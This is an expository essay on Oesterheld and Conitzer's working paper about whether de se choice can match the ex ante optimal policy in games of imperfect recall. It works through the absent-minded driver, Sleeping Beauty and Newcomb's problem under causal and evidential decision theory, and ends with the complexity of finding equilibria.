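# Oesterheld and Conitzer on whether de se choice can be ex ante reasonable under imperfect recall

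## The absent-minded driver and the question the paper asks

In the absent-minded driver problem, a man must find his way home along a highway with two identical exits, and on reaching an exit he cannot recall whether he has already passed one. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) used the problem in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* to show that a forgetful person's best plan can look like a mistake as they carry it out. In the working paper "Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?", the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer ask when the plan made in advance and the choice made on the spot can agree.

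The driver sits in a bar late at night, planning his trip. The first exit leads into a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he drives past both he cannot turn back, and he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). He would like to pass the first exit and take the second, but he knows that he will be unable to tell them apart, so any instruction he gives himself applies to both. What he can do is fix a probability p of continuing, with a fresh draw at each exit. He then takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, takes the second with probability p(1 − p), and passes both with probability p². Judged from the bar, the policy is worth

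U(p) = 0·(1 − p) + 4·p(1 − p) + 1·p² = 4p − 3p².

The derivative, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the value is 4/3. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, while tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 5/4. Randomizing helps because it gives him a chance of acting differently at the two exits. Tossing a coin once in the bar wouldn't help, since it would only commit him to always leaving or always continuing.

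### The paradox

Suppose the driver cannot randomize. His best plan is then to continue at every exit, for a payoff of 1. When he comes to an exit, he gives credence 1/2 to being at each of the two, since his plan takes him past both. Leaving now would yield 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so it seems worth 2, twice as much as the plan. Yet he has learned nothing new, because he knew in the bar that he would come to an exit, and his preferences haven't changed. The case for leaving also fails if he is the sort of driver who acts on it, because such a driver never reaches the second exit. He must then be at the first, where he should drive on.

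Allowing him to randomize does not remove the conflict. Let a be his credence that he is at the first exit, and let him reconsider p for this exit and any later one. He now expects

a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p),

which is largest at p = (7a − 3)/(6a), or at 0 if that number is negative. The answer is 2/3, his original plan, only if a = 1, that is, only if he is certain that he has not passed an exit yet. Piccione and Rubinstein find such a belief unreasonable. A driver who continues two times in three reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, which suggests a = 3/5. With that credence the formula recommends p = 1/3, and the change looks like an improvement from 1.6 to 1.8. If he made it at every exit, however, the value of his trip as judged from the bar would fall from 4/3 to 1.

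Two principles conflict here: that the driver need not reconsider a plan that was optimal unless his information or preferences have changed, and that he should maximize expected payoff at each moment, given what he then believes. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they say they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. Part of the difficulty is that the calculation at the exit rests on two assumptions that are open to question, one about where the driver should think he is and the other about what his choice at this exit implies for his choice at the other.

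### Forgetting, belief and choice

Game theorists draw a problem like this as a tree of decision points and group the points that a player cannot tell apart into an *information set*. The driver's two exits form one information set. A *policy* assigns a probability to each action at each information set. The driver has one information set and two actions, so his policy is the single number p. A policy is *ex ante optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected payoff before the game begins. Here, p = 2/3 is ex ante optimal.

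A game has *imperfect recall* if the player at some point no longer knows something she knew or did earlier. The driver at the second exit has forgotten that he already made a choice. This form of imperfect recall is called *absentmindedness*, and it occurs when one play of the game passes through the same information set more than once. In milder cases, a player may learn the outcome of a chance event and forget it before she has to use it, without ever reaching the same information set twice. The distinction matters for randomizing because without absentmindedness, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one. Piccione and Rubinstein trace this result to John Isbell in 1957.

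The same mathematics also describes cases where nobody forgets anything, such as an organization whose members follow common instructions and cannot talk to each other. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, add the case of a computer program that runs in many copies, where one copy has no access to another's observations.

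Philosophers know the difficulty best from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday. After each waking they erase her memory of it, so she cannot tell the wakings apart. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

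Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, gives the standard argument for each of the two popular answers. "Halfers" answer 1/2 because that was Beauty's credence on Sunday, and she always knew that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" answer 1/3 because, over many repetitions, only a third of all wakings follow heads. The names refer to methods, which give other fractions in other examples and can serve as rules for *self-locating belief*, credence about which decision point one is now at. Such credence is harder to determine for the driver than for Beauty. The coin alone determines how often she wakes, but the driver's chance of reaching the second exit depends on his own policy, so he cannot work out where he probably is without a view about what he does at exits.

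A belief about location does not settle what to do either. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) values an act by what it would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the relevant dependence as "causal rather than merely evidential". Turning off at one exit does not cause the driver to turn off at the other, so a driver who reasons causally holds his behaviour at the other exit fixed when he compares leaving with continuing. If he otherwise always continues, leaving once yields 0 or 4, as in the paradox.

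*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) values an act by what one should expect given that one does it. The driver is in the same state of mind at both exits, so leaving at one is strong evidence that he leaves at the other too. But a driver who leaves at every exit takes the first one, so his payoff is 0 rather than the supposed 2.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from Newcomb's problem, the standard example on which EDT and CDT disagree. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A powerful predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, since those who do can expect to find the million. CDT recommends taking both, since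 her choice cannot change what the closed box already contains.

### Two viewpoints and three demands

The paper's title names two viewpoints. From the *ex ante* viewpoint, the agent considers the whole game before it begins and asks which policy she would want to commit to. When she chooses *de se* (Latin for "of oneself"), she is at a decision point during the game, forms beliefs about which one it is, and compares the expected utilities of her options from there. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether there is a decision theory, and a rule for self-locating belief to go with it, under which an agent who chooses de se at every decision point can still act as the ex ante optimal policy prescribes.

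The driver's beliefs, and often the effects of her act, depend on how she behaves elsewhere, so she cannot work out the best act without first assuming something about that behavior. The usual procedure is to suppose that she follows some policy, derive her beliefs from it, and check whether she would do better to depart from it at any information set she reaches. If she would not, the policy is an *equilibrium* of that combination of decision theory and belief rule. The term comes from games with several players, and it fits because the driver at one exit and the driver at the other are rather like two players who cannot confer.

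Another question is whether the gain from deviating from a policy should be measured from the present moment or from the start of the game. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), measure it from the start (ex ante) for AI agents and teams, although each decision still controls only the present information set or decision point. They add that this has a technical advantage, because if a policy never reaches some information set, what the agent would do there doesn't affect ex ante utility. A de se reasoner would need beliefs about being there even though the policy rules it out.

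"Ex ante reasonable" can be read in more than one way, and the choice of reading matters. On one reading, the ex ante optimal policy must be an equilibrium, so that an agent who starts with it never finds a reason to abandon it. The driver who reasons causally and cannot randomize fails to meet even this requirement, because his best plan is to continue but leaving seems to him worth more. This is one reason Cooper and colleagues let their agents randomize. Their version of CDT works badly without randomization, and they refer to the working paper on this point.

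A much stronger reading requires every equilibrium to be an ex ante optimal policy. De se reasoning would then lead the agent to the best policy, whereas the weaker requirement only keeps her there once she has found it. Conitzer's Three Awakenings example shows the difference. Beauty wakes three times, with no coin toss, and each time presses Left or Right. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. If she always presses Right and reasons causally, she will stick to Right, because a single press of Left would reduce her payout from $100 to nothing. Yet always pressing Left would have earned her $200, and the best random policy, which presses Right with a probability of about 0.15, is worth about $221. No rule for self-locating belief can help her, because her credence should plainly be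 1/3 for each day and the payouts are the same whichever day it is. CDT therefore can't meet the stronger requirement, whatever one thinks about Sleeping Beauty.

A weaker requirement is that the agent avoid sure loss, and in particular that she never accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look acceptable when offered but together lose money whatever happens. An agent who follows the ex ante optimal policy meets this requirement as long as she could have declined every bet, but an agent at a poor equilibrium may not. If every payout in Three Awakenings were $150 lower, a Beauty who always pressed Right would be certain to lose $50, although she would have gained $50 by always pressing Left.

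The working paper's main positive results satisfy the first reading. Tewolde and colleagues credit Oesterheld and Conitzer with showing that an ex ante optimal policy is always an equilibrium both of CDT paired with a rule called generalized thirding and of EDT paired with one called generalized double halfing. They name Piccione and Rubinstein as forerunners. An equilibrium of either pairing is not always ex ante optimal.

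### Where the paper comes from

Conitzer had approached the problem through Sleeping Beauty in earlier papers. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* he proved that a thirder who follows CDT maximizes her ex ante payout in what he called additive games, and that a halfer who follows CDT sometimes does not. In an additive game, no action affects how often the player wakes or what she will know later, and each action contributes separately to the payout. This excludes Three Awakenings and also the driver, whose first choice decides whether he has a second. Conitzer could not rule out that some other natural class of games would favour halfing. He also allowed that a determined halfer might adopt EDT, or might deny that Beauty, once awake, should still care about her payout as judged on Sunday.

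Adopting EDT also had problems. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), Conitzer constructed a variant of the problem in which, he argued, followers of EDT accept a sure loss. It was also unclear what halfers are committed to outside the original story, because they disagree about how their answer extends to other cases and often give no full rule. Some state the Halfer Rule, which Conitzer criticizes in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015). Anyone asking whether halfing could guide action well therefore first had to specify the version of halfing and the kind of evidential reasoner.

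Oesterheld and Conitzer took up these questions for single-player games of imperfect recall in general, including the driver's. A biography on Underline, which hosts conference talks, describes Oesterheld as a doctoral student in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, supervised by Conitzer. Other researchers cite a 2022 version of the paper and a 2024 version, whose title adds the words "a complete analysis". In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still list the paper as a working paper and cite it for both the equilibrium concept based on EDT and the link between CDT's verdicts and the slope of the ex ante payoff.

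## Causal decision theory with generalized thirding

To weigh his options at an exit, the driver needs a credence for each of the two places he might be. *Generalized thirding* (GT) derives these credences from his policy. For a decision point h in an information set I,

credence in h = P(h) ÷ (sum of P(h′) over all points h′ in I),

where P(h) is the probability that the policy brings him to h. The sum is the expected number of visits to the information set. Piccione and Rubinstein proposed the rule under the name "consistency", with frequencies in mind. If the driver made the same trip again and again, his credence in each exit would match its share of all his arrivals at exits. Without absentmindedness, the sum is simply the probability of reaching the information set, and the rule reduces to ordinary conditional probability. With absentmindedness, the sum can exceed one.

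The rule gives the thirder's answer in Sleeping Beauty. Each of Beauty's three possible wakings happens with probability 1/2, so the expected number of wakings is 3/2, and her credence in each is 1/2 divided by 3/2, or 1/3.

The driver always reaches the first exit, and he reaches the second with probability p, his probability of continuing. He therefore expects 1 + p visits, and his credences are 1/(1 + p) for the first exit and p/(1 + p) for the second. CDT has him compare his two actions while holding his behaviour at the other exit fixed. If he continues at the first exit, he will follow his policy at the second and can expect 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. If he continues at the second, he gets 1. Exiting yields 0 at the first and 4 at the second. Weighted by his credences, the two actions are worth

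continuing: [(4 − 3p) + p]/(1 + p) = (4 − 2p)/(1 + p)

exiting: 4p/(1 + p).

Exiting and continuing are both worth 8/5 when p = 2/3, which is also the best plan the driver could make at the bar. For smaller p continuing looks better, and for larger p exiting does, so 2/3 is the only equilibrium. At 2/3, following the plan is permitted but not required, because any other probability of continuing at this exit would seem just as good to the driver.

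Although the driver at the exit now agrees with the plan, he values the trip at 8/5, whereas in the bar he valued it at 4/3. The value is higher because GT gives double weight to trips that reach both exits, and those trips never end in the disastrous area. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to commentators, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) report Grove and Halpern's observation that the driver would refuse 4/3 to abandon the trip at an exit, though in the bar he thought that a fair price. Refusing does not harm him if the offer comes at every exit, since always accepting and always refusing are both worth 4/3 as judged from the bar.

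### The slope argument

The agreement at 2/3 does not depend on the particular payoffs. The advantage of continuing over exiting is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). Multiplying it by the expected number of visits, 1 + p, gives 4 − 6p, the derivative of the ex ante value 4p − 3p². A similar relation holds in every single-player game of imperfect recall.

To see why, suppose that a player makes some action a slightly more likely at one information set. On each visit, with a small probability ε, she takes a instead of doing what her policy prescribes. She might make this substitution twice in one play, but the chance of that is of order ε², which is negligible when ε is small enough. Nearly all of the effect on the ex ante value therefore comes from plays in which she substitutes a exactly once. She does so at point h with a probability of about ε·P(h), and what she gains is the value of taking a at h and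 following her policy everywhere else, minus the value of following her policy at h too. That is also the gain that CDT assigns to a at h. Adding up over the points in the information set gives

change in ex ante value ≈ ε × sum of [P(h) × causal gain from a at h]

= ε × expected visits × expected causal gain from a.

The second line uses generalized thirding (GT), under which P(h) is the credence in h times the expected number of visits. If the policy is ex ante optimal, no small change can raise its value, so no action can have a positive expected gain, and the policy is an equilibrium.

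Piccione and Rubinstein proved this in 1997 by comparing the partial derivatives of the expected payoff, which is a polynomial in the probabilities of the actions. They called the condition "modified multiself consistency" because it treats the player at each visit as a separate self who takes the others' behaviour as given. According to Cooper and colleagues, Oesterheld and Conitzer drew on that proof to show that a policy is an equilibrium of CDT with GT if and only if the expected payoff has no positive slope towards any action. In optimization terms, Tewolde and colleagues describe the equilibria as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the ex ante problem, meaning the policies that pass the standard first-order test for a maximum. Since a best policy always exists, an equilibrium always exists too.

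### Two conditions

The argument relies on small changes in probability, which a driver who cannot randomize cannot make. He has only two policies, and neither is an equilibrium. If he always continues, exiting looks better, as in the paradox. If he always exits, he must be at the first exit, and continuing once would take him to the second, where he would exit as usual and collect 4.

How much this matters depends on whether we can assume that a reasoner always has a coin. Piccione and Rubinstein reject the suggestion that the case without randomization is uninteresting, and think the paradox appears there in full strength. They argue that rationality concerns choice from a given set of alternatives, which need not include a randomizing device. If they are right, CDT with GT resolves the paradox only for drivers who can randomize.

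The other condition is that the driver must control only what he does at the present exit. Suppose instead, as in the original paradox, that he takes a new probability q to govern this exit and any later one, while his credences still reflect his old policy p. Putting GT's credence in the first exit, a = 1/(1 + p), into the earlier formula for his best choice, (7a − 3)/(6a), gives q = (4 − 3p)/6. He will keep his policy only if q = p, which happens at p = 4/9. He then exits with probability 5/9, and the trip is worth 32/27 (about 1.19) instead of 4/3.

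A driver who thinks that his choice at the first exit also settles the second counts the second exit's contribution twice. In the correct slope, 4 − 6p, the first exit contributes 4 − 3p and the second contributes −3p. This driver already gets the whole slope from the first exit alone, then adds −3p again for the possibility that he is at the second, which makes 4 − 9p. His view is also odd because he treats his choice as deciding what he does at the exit ahead, but as having no bearing on whether he drove past the one behind.

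Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued in 1997 that the driver can determine his action only at the exit where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein find that assumption plausible but not compulsory. They ask why anyone should think that the driver's change of action now is a one-time event, and no evidence of what he will do later, when he will face identical circumstances again. This is a fair question for CDT, but it does not support 5/9, because the change would also be evidence of what he did earlier.

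They also give a test that seems to favour 5/9. A program chooses for the driver at each exit, and he may either accept its output or replace it with another program that continues with some fixed probability from then on. If the original program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3, replacing it looks better to him, just as changing his plan did in the paradox. But the option to replace the program changes the game. Replacing it at the first exit lowers his expected payoff by 1/3, while replacing it at the second, which he reaches with probability 2/3, raises it by 1. If he replaces it with a small probability ε at each exit, his expected gain, judged from the bar, is therefore about ε/3. Always accepting is no longer the best advance plan, so CDT with GT is right not to endorse it.

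### Equilibria that are not optimal

A policy can pass the first-order test without being the best one. Suppose a player visits a single information set twice and chooses A or B each time. She receives 1 if she chooses A twice, 2 if she chooses B twice, and nothing otherwise. If she chooses A with probability x at each visit, her expected payoff is x² + 2(1 − x)². GT gives each visit a credence of 1/2 whatever she does. If her policy at the other visit is held fixed, choosing A is worth x and choosing B is worth 2(1 − x).

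| Policy | Causal value of A | Causal value of B | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

All three policies are equilibria, and the mixed one is the worst policy in the game. It is an equilibrium because the ex ante value is flat at its minimum as well as at its maximum. But it is unstable, because if she made either action slightly more likely, that action would look better and she would have reason to make it more likely still. Always choosing A is more stable, because a single switch to B would lose her the 1 she would have received, and even a small shift in her probabilities would make her worse off.

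Tewolde and colleagues give a different kind of example, in which the player's policy earns nothing and she can earn 5 only by departing from it twice in the same play. A single departure gains nothing, so CDT permits the policy. Yet if she gave the two actions her policy leaves out a small total probability ε, her expected payoff would rise by an amount proportional to ε², so its slope at ε = 0 is zero.

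Games with several players raise the same difficulty. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend to such games the assumption that a player controls only her present action, and prove that every finite game then has an equilibrium. Without the assumption, a game may have no equilibrium if players can randomize only as they act. In their example, an absent-minded driver is fleeing a policeman, who waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond the second. A camera at the second exit ensures that she is caught if she leaves there. In one equilibrium under their assumption, the policeman waits at the first exit and the driver always exits, so he catches her. Continuing just once would not help, because she would then take the second exit and be caught by the camera, but she would escape if she always continued. Lambert and colleagues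 accept that their approach is less suitable when a player plausibly has more control over her future actions.

### Newcomb's problem

In the driver's case, the choices that match his present one are his own. In Newcomb's problem the match is between a choice and a prediction, and CDT ordinarily recommends taking both boxes. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a different self-locating belief could change that recommendation. Suppose that the predictor works by simulating the agent, who cannot tell whether she is the simulation or the real person, and who gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. If she is the simulation, taking only the closed box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If she is real, it costs her the $1,000 in the open box. Taking one box is therefore better by

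0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Since the agent chooses twice, once in the simulation and once in reality, the slope argument requires multiplying by two. This gives $999,000, the difference between a sure million and a sure thousand. The calculation assumes that a simulated agent cares about the money the real one will receive, and Cooper and colleagues build this in by attaching utility only to the final outcome. They do not claim the idea is new, and they list predecessors including a 2005 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Oesterheld and Conitzer's working paper.

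A less reliable predictor brings back Sleeping Beauty. Suppose that the predictor is right 75% of the time, so that taking one box is worth $750,000 ex ante and taking both is worth $251,000. Cooper and colleagues model this with a coin. After heads, the predictor fills the closed box at random. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. There is one choice after heads and there are two after tails, so GT gives a credence of 1/3 to being the simulation, whereas halfing gives 1/4. With GT the advantage of taking one box is

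1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667,

and multiplying by the expected 3/2 choices gives $499,000, the ex ante difference again. Halfing also favours one box here, but only because the open box holds so little. If it held $400,000, taking one box would still be better ex ante, by $750,000 to $650,000. A causal reasoner with GT would agree, while one with the halfer's credence of 1/4 would take both.

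### Dependence without simulation

A predictor might study the agent without simulating her, and a twin might just think as she does. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps still think she might be the prediction. On this view, whether she identifies with something should depend only on how it behaves or functions, and the prediction matches her action.

They first look for an equivalent problem with simulations in it. In one of the paper's cases, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who wakes twice with no memory between and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Theodora's probability of cooperating depends on Dorothea's as if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times at each waking and followed the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is the real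 one is only 1/7. The best policy, cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, is an equilibrium. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, and so is cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy of all.

Some kinds of dependence cannot come from any finite number of sampled actions, for example one that involves a square root. For these, Cooper and colleagues propose "generalised generalised thirding", which requires only that the dependence be differentiable. Let F be the function that turns the agent's policy π into the behaviour of a predictor or twin. When she shifts her policy by a small amount ε towards action a, the other's behaviour shifts by approximately

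ε × ρ × (τ(a) − F(π)),

where ρ is a non-negative weight and τ(a) is a probability distribution over actions. She then makes her credence in being at each of the other's decision points proportional to ρ times the expected number of visits there. If she is at one of them, she supposes that choosing a makes the other act according to τ(a). For an exact copy, ρ can be 1 and τ(a) can be a itself, which gives back ordinary GT. The equilibria are again the policies at which no shift has a positive slope, and they include every ex ante optimal policy.

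For the 75% predictor, one can set ρ to 1 and let τ fill the box with probability 0.75 if the agent takes one box and 0.25 if she takes both. Her credence in being the prediction is then 1/2, and the advantage of taking one box is 0.5 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $249,500, which doubled is again $499,000. The credence has changed from 1/3 to 1/2 but the verdict is the same, and Cooper and colleagues note that infinitely many weights are admissible. It is therefore hard to read the credence as an estimate of where the agent really is, and it looks more like a device for reproducing the ex ante slope.

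The extension has other drawbacks. If two twins wear shoes of different colours, each can see which twin she is, but for the method to work she may have to give some credence to being the other. A causal decision theorist might also reject the standard of success, since Cooper and colleagues judge policies by what one should expect given that the agent follows them. In Newcomb's problem, if the prediction were based on her DNA, a causal reasoner planning at any time after her birth would still plan to take both boxes.

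The method also requires the agent to randomize independently at each decision point. Suppose an agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes, and a predictor has put $3 in whichever box her simulation did not take, or in a random one if it took neither. With independent randomization, choosing a box by coin toss earns her $0.50 on average. If she and the simulation must share a coin toss, she never gets the $3 and the best policy is to decline. But an agent who expects to decline believes the $3 is in a random box, so she expects to gain $0.50 by buying one.

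The approach fails altogether when the prediction depends discontinuously on the agent's policy. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any positive probability that the agent will drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to her, poisoned wine −100 and abstaining 0, so the best policy is never to drink. Suppose she expects to follow that policy. If she is the prediction, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink. If she is the real agent, the wine is safe and she would enjoy it. Any positive credence in being real therefore makes CDT recommend drinking. Cooper and colleagues prove that no rule for self-locating belief can solve this problem for CDT, provided that the rule gives some credence to being an exact copy that might exist, lets her choice as that copy affect what the copy does, and gives no credence to situations that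 her policy rules out.

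## Evidential decision theory with generalized double halfing

An evidential reasoner has no trouble with the poisoned wine, because anyone who drinks it should expect that the predictor has poisoned the bottle. But EDT needs a different belief rule from CDT. GT already gives double weight to trips that reach both exits, so a driver who also assumed he acts the same way at both would count the second exit twice.

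*Generalized double halfing* (GDH) assigns credence to whole plays of the game, from the start to a final outcome. In an information set I,

credence in play z = P(z) ÷ P(I) if z passes through I, and 0 if it does not,

where P(z) is the probability that the policy leads to z, and P(I) is the probability that the player reaches I at least once. The rule then splits each play's credence evenly among its visits to I. As Tewolde and colleagues note, Piccione and Rubinstein had introduced it under the name "z-consistency".

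Every trip reaches at least one exit, so P(I) is 1 for the driver. He gives credence 1 − p to trips that end at the first exit and p to trips that go further, and he splits the p equally between the two exits. His credence is therefore 1 − p/2 for being at the first exit and p/2 for being at the second. If p = 2/3, these are 2/3 and 1/3, whereas GT gives 3/5 and 2/5.

### Why "double", and which halfing

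When Beauty wakes, GDH gives 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two wakings that follow tails. Suppose that on Monday, after she has been awake for a while, the experimenters always tell her what day it is. If she drops the 1/4 for Tuesday and rescales the rest, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, the answer that David Lewis defended in 2001. Under GDH, she instead considers again which plays fit her situation. She hears the announcement however the coin lands, so her credence in heads is still 1/2. The view is called "double" halfing because her credence is 1/2 both before and after the news. Conitzer, citing work by Kai Draper and Joel Pust, reports that Lewis's answer exposes her to a simple Dutch book, in which a bookie sells her one bet on Sunday, when her credence in heads is 1/2, and another on Monday, when it is 2/3.

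GDH treats whole plays as the Halfer Rule does, eliminating the possibilities that the evidence excludes and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest. The example that Conitzer calls devastating for that rule therefore also applies to GDH. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. She sees the result of one fair coin on Monday and of another on Tuesday, but cannot tell the coins or the days apart. If she sees heads, the rule excludes only the case of two tails and gives 1/3 to each of the other three. Her credence that the coins match is then 1/3, and by symmetry it is also 1/3 if she sees tails. Yet seeing one fair coin gives her no evidence about whether the two match, and on Sunday she rightly thought the chance was 1/2. Even stranger, her credence returns to 1/2 as soon as she learns the day, whichever day it is.

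As a belief, this is hard to defend. As an input to EDT it works well. Suppose that whenever she sees heads, Beauty may pay c for a ticket that is worth 1 if the coins match. If both coins landed heads, she sees heads twice and buys two winning tickets. If the coins differ, she buys one losing ticket. With GDH, she values buying at

1/3 × 2(1 − c) − 2/3 × c = (2 − 4c)/3,

so she buys whenever the price is below 1/2, as she would have wanted on Sunday.

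Conitzer also considers a version of halfing on which Beauty treats her present waking as a random draw from all her wakings. She is then twice as likely to see heads if both coins landed heads as if only one did, so after seeing heads her credence in a match is a sensible 1/2. But she values the ticket at 1/2 × 2(1 − c) − 1/2 × c = 1 − 3c/2 and will pay up to 2/3 for it, so this more believable version of halfing leads an evidential reasoner to overpay. It also makes her credence depend on what happens on days she can rule out. If the experimenters let her sleep through the tails days, her credence in a match after seeing heads falls back to 1/3.

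### The match with the advance plan

Suppose that the driver considers continuing with probability q. As an evidential reasoner, he takes q to describe both exits, including one he may already have passed. His credences in the three possible trips are then 1 − q, q(1 − q) and q², and he values the choice at

0 × (1 − q) + 4 × q(1 − q) + 1 × q² = 4q − 3q².

This is the value he would have calculated in the bar. The best choice is again 2/3, and he values the trip at 4/3, whereas CDT with GT gives 8/5. Since each payoff belongs to a whole trip, how he divides a trip's credence between the exits doesn't affect his decision.

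It matters that the driver's beliefs change with the choice he is considering. Suppose instead that he kept the credence a = 2/3 in being at the first exit that his old plan gave him, and let q govern only this exit and any later one. He would then continue with probability 5/12, according to the formula (7a − 3)/(6a) from the original paradox. The evidential driver avoids this mistake because a lower q also makes it less likely that he has already driven past an exit.

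The agreement with the advance plan extends to every single-player game. Suppose that a player at information set I considers a new set of action probabilities α for use there. Her choice of α cannot change the probability of reaching I, because she never uses α before she first arrives. Nor can it affect the plays that miss I altogether. Their contribution to the ex ante value is therefore a constant, M, and

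ex ante value of α = P(I) × de se value of α + M.

If the rest of the policy is held fixed, any α that maximizes the de se value also maximizes the ex ante value. No change at a single information set can improve an ex ante optimal policy, so such a policy is always an equilibrium of EDT with GDH. Tewolde and colleagues give this proof and describe it as conceptually close to the work of Piccione and Rubinstein and of Oesterheld and Conitzer.

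This argument covers changes in probability of any size, not only the small ones that the slope argument for CDT with GT covers, so it applies even to a driver who cannot randomize. Such a driver compares always exiting, worth 0, with always continuing, worth 1, and continues as planned.

### Where the pairings differ

In the earlier game with one information set, where two As pay 1, two Bs pay 2 and one of each pays nothing, CDT with GT permits always choosing A. An evidential reasoner expects to make the same choice both times, so she compares 1 with 2 and chooses B. In any game with a single information set, the equilibria of EDT with GDH are exactly the ex ante optimal policies. This result also applies to Three Awakenings, because Beauty cannot tell her three awakenings apart.

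The advantage disappears if the player can tell the two choices apart. Suppose she makes one in a red room and the other in a blue room, with the same payoffs. Her choice in the red room no longer determines her choice in the blue room, and the pairing holds her blue-room policy fixed. If that policy is A, she should choose A in the red room too.

| Policy | Ex ante value | CDT with GT, one information set | EDT with GDH, one information set | Either pairing, two information sets |
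|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Always B | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| A with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The last column covers both pairings because they coincide in games without absentmindedness, where no play visits an information set twice. In these games, GT and GDH give the same credences, and there is no second visit for the decision theories to treat differently. Tewolde and colleagues suggest picturing an equilibrium of EDT with GDH as an equilibrium among several players who each control one information set and all receive the same payoff. These players can settle on a poor combination of strategies that none of them can improve alone.

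Every equilibrium of EDT with GDH is also an equilibrium of CDT with GT, because if no change at an information set can improve a policy, no small change can either. Checking the evidential condition takes more work, because an evidential reasoner has to consider mixtures of actions, while a causal reasoner need only compare single actions. For example, in the game by Tewolde and colleagues, a player can earn 5 only by departing from her policy twice, with a different action each time. Switching entirely to either action earns nothing, but mixing them equally earns 5/4 in expectation.

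With more than one player, the evidential condition can be impossible to meet. *Imperfect-Recall Games* takes up equilibria in this wider setting, and a forgetful penalty kick shows the difficulty. The kicker chooses left or right twice, without knowing at either point whether she has already chosen. She shoots properly only if her choices agree, and she scores, for a payoff of 1, if the goalkeeper jumps the other way. If she chooses left with probability x each time and the goalkeeper jumps left with probability y, she can expect

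x²(1 − y) + (1 − x)²y.

Whatever y is, an evidential kicker does best with x at 0 or 1, because if she mixes, her choices may not match. But a goalkeeper who expects this jumps to the side she has picked, and she then prefers the other side, so there is no equilibrium. CDT with GT does allow one, in which both players toss fair coins and the kicker scores a quarter of the time. This fits the proof by Lambert and colleagues that every finite game has an equilibrium of the causal kind.

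### The search for a good policy

Tewolde and colleagues state all three conditions as optimization conditions. An ex ante optimal policy is a global maximum of the ex ante value. In an equilibrium of EDT with GDH, the probabilities at each information set maximize that value when the probabilities at all other information sets are held fixed. An equilibrium of CDT with GT is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, which only has to satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum.

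| Policy sought | Condition on the ex ante value | Difficulty of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante optimal | Global maximum | NP-hard |
| Equilibrium of EDT with GDH | Maximum over each block | No efficient approximation scheme unless NP = ZPP |
| Equilibrium of CDT with GT | KKT point | CLS-complete in many familiar games |

Finding the best policy is NP-hard even in games with one information set and a tree only three steps deep. This means that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP, a large class that includes many problems with no known fast algorithm. In those games the evidential equilibria are the best policies, so they are no easier to find. No algorithm can approximate them arbitrarily closely in time that grows only polynomially with the precision unless NP = ZPP, which would mean that randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP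 quickly and without error.

CLS (continuous local search) is a class of problems that one can solve by moving uphill until the ground is level, though this can take very long. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding an approximate equilibrium of CDT with GT is as hard as anything in CLS. They also show that it is no harder than that in games such as the driver's and variants of Sleeping Beauty, where a lower bound on the positive visit frequencies is easy to compute. They ask whether this relative ease counts in favour of CDT with GT, "at least for certain purposes". It is a good reason to search for the equilibria of CDT with GT, but it gives little reason to think that an agent at a bad equilibrium is choosing well.

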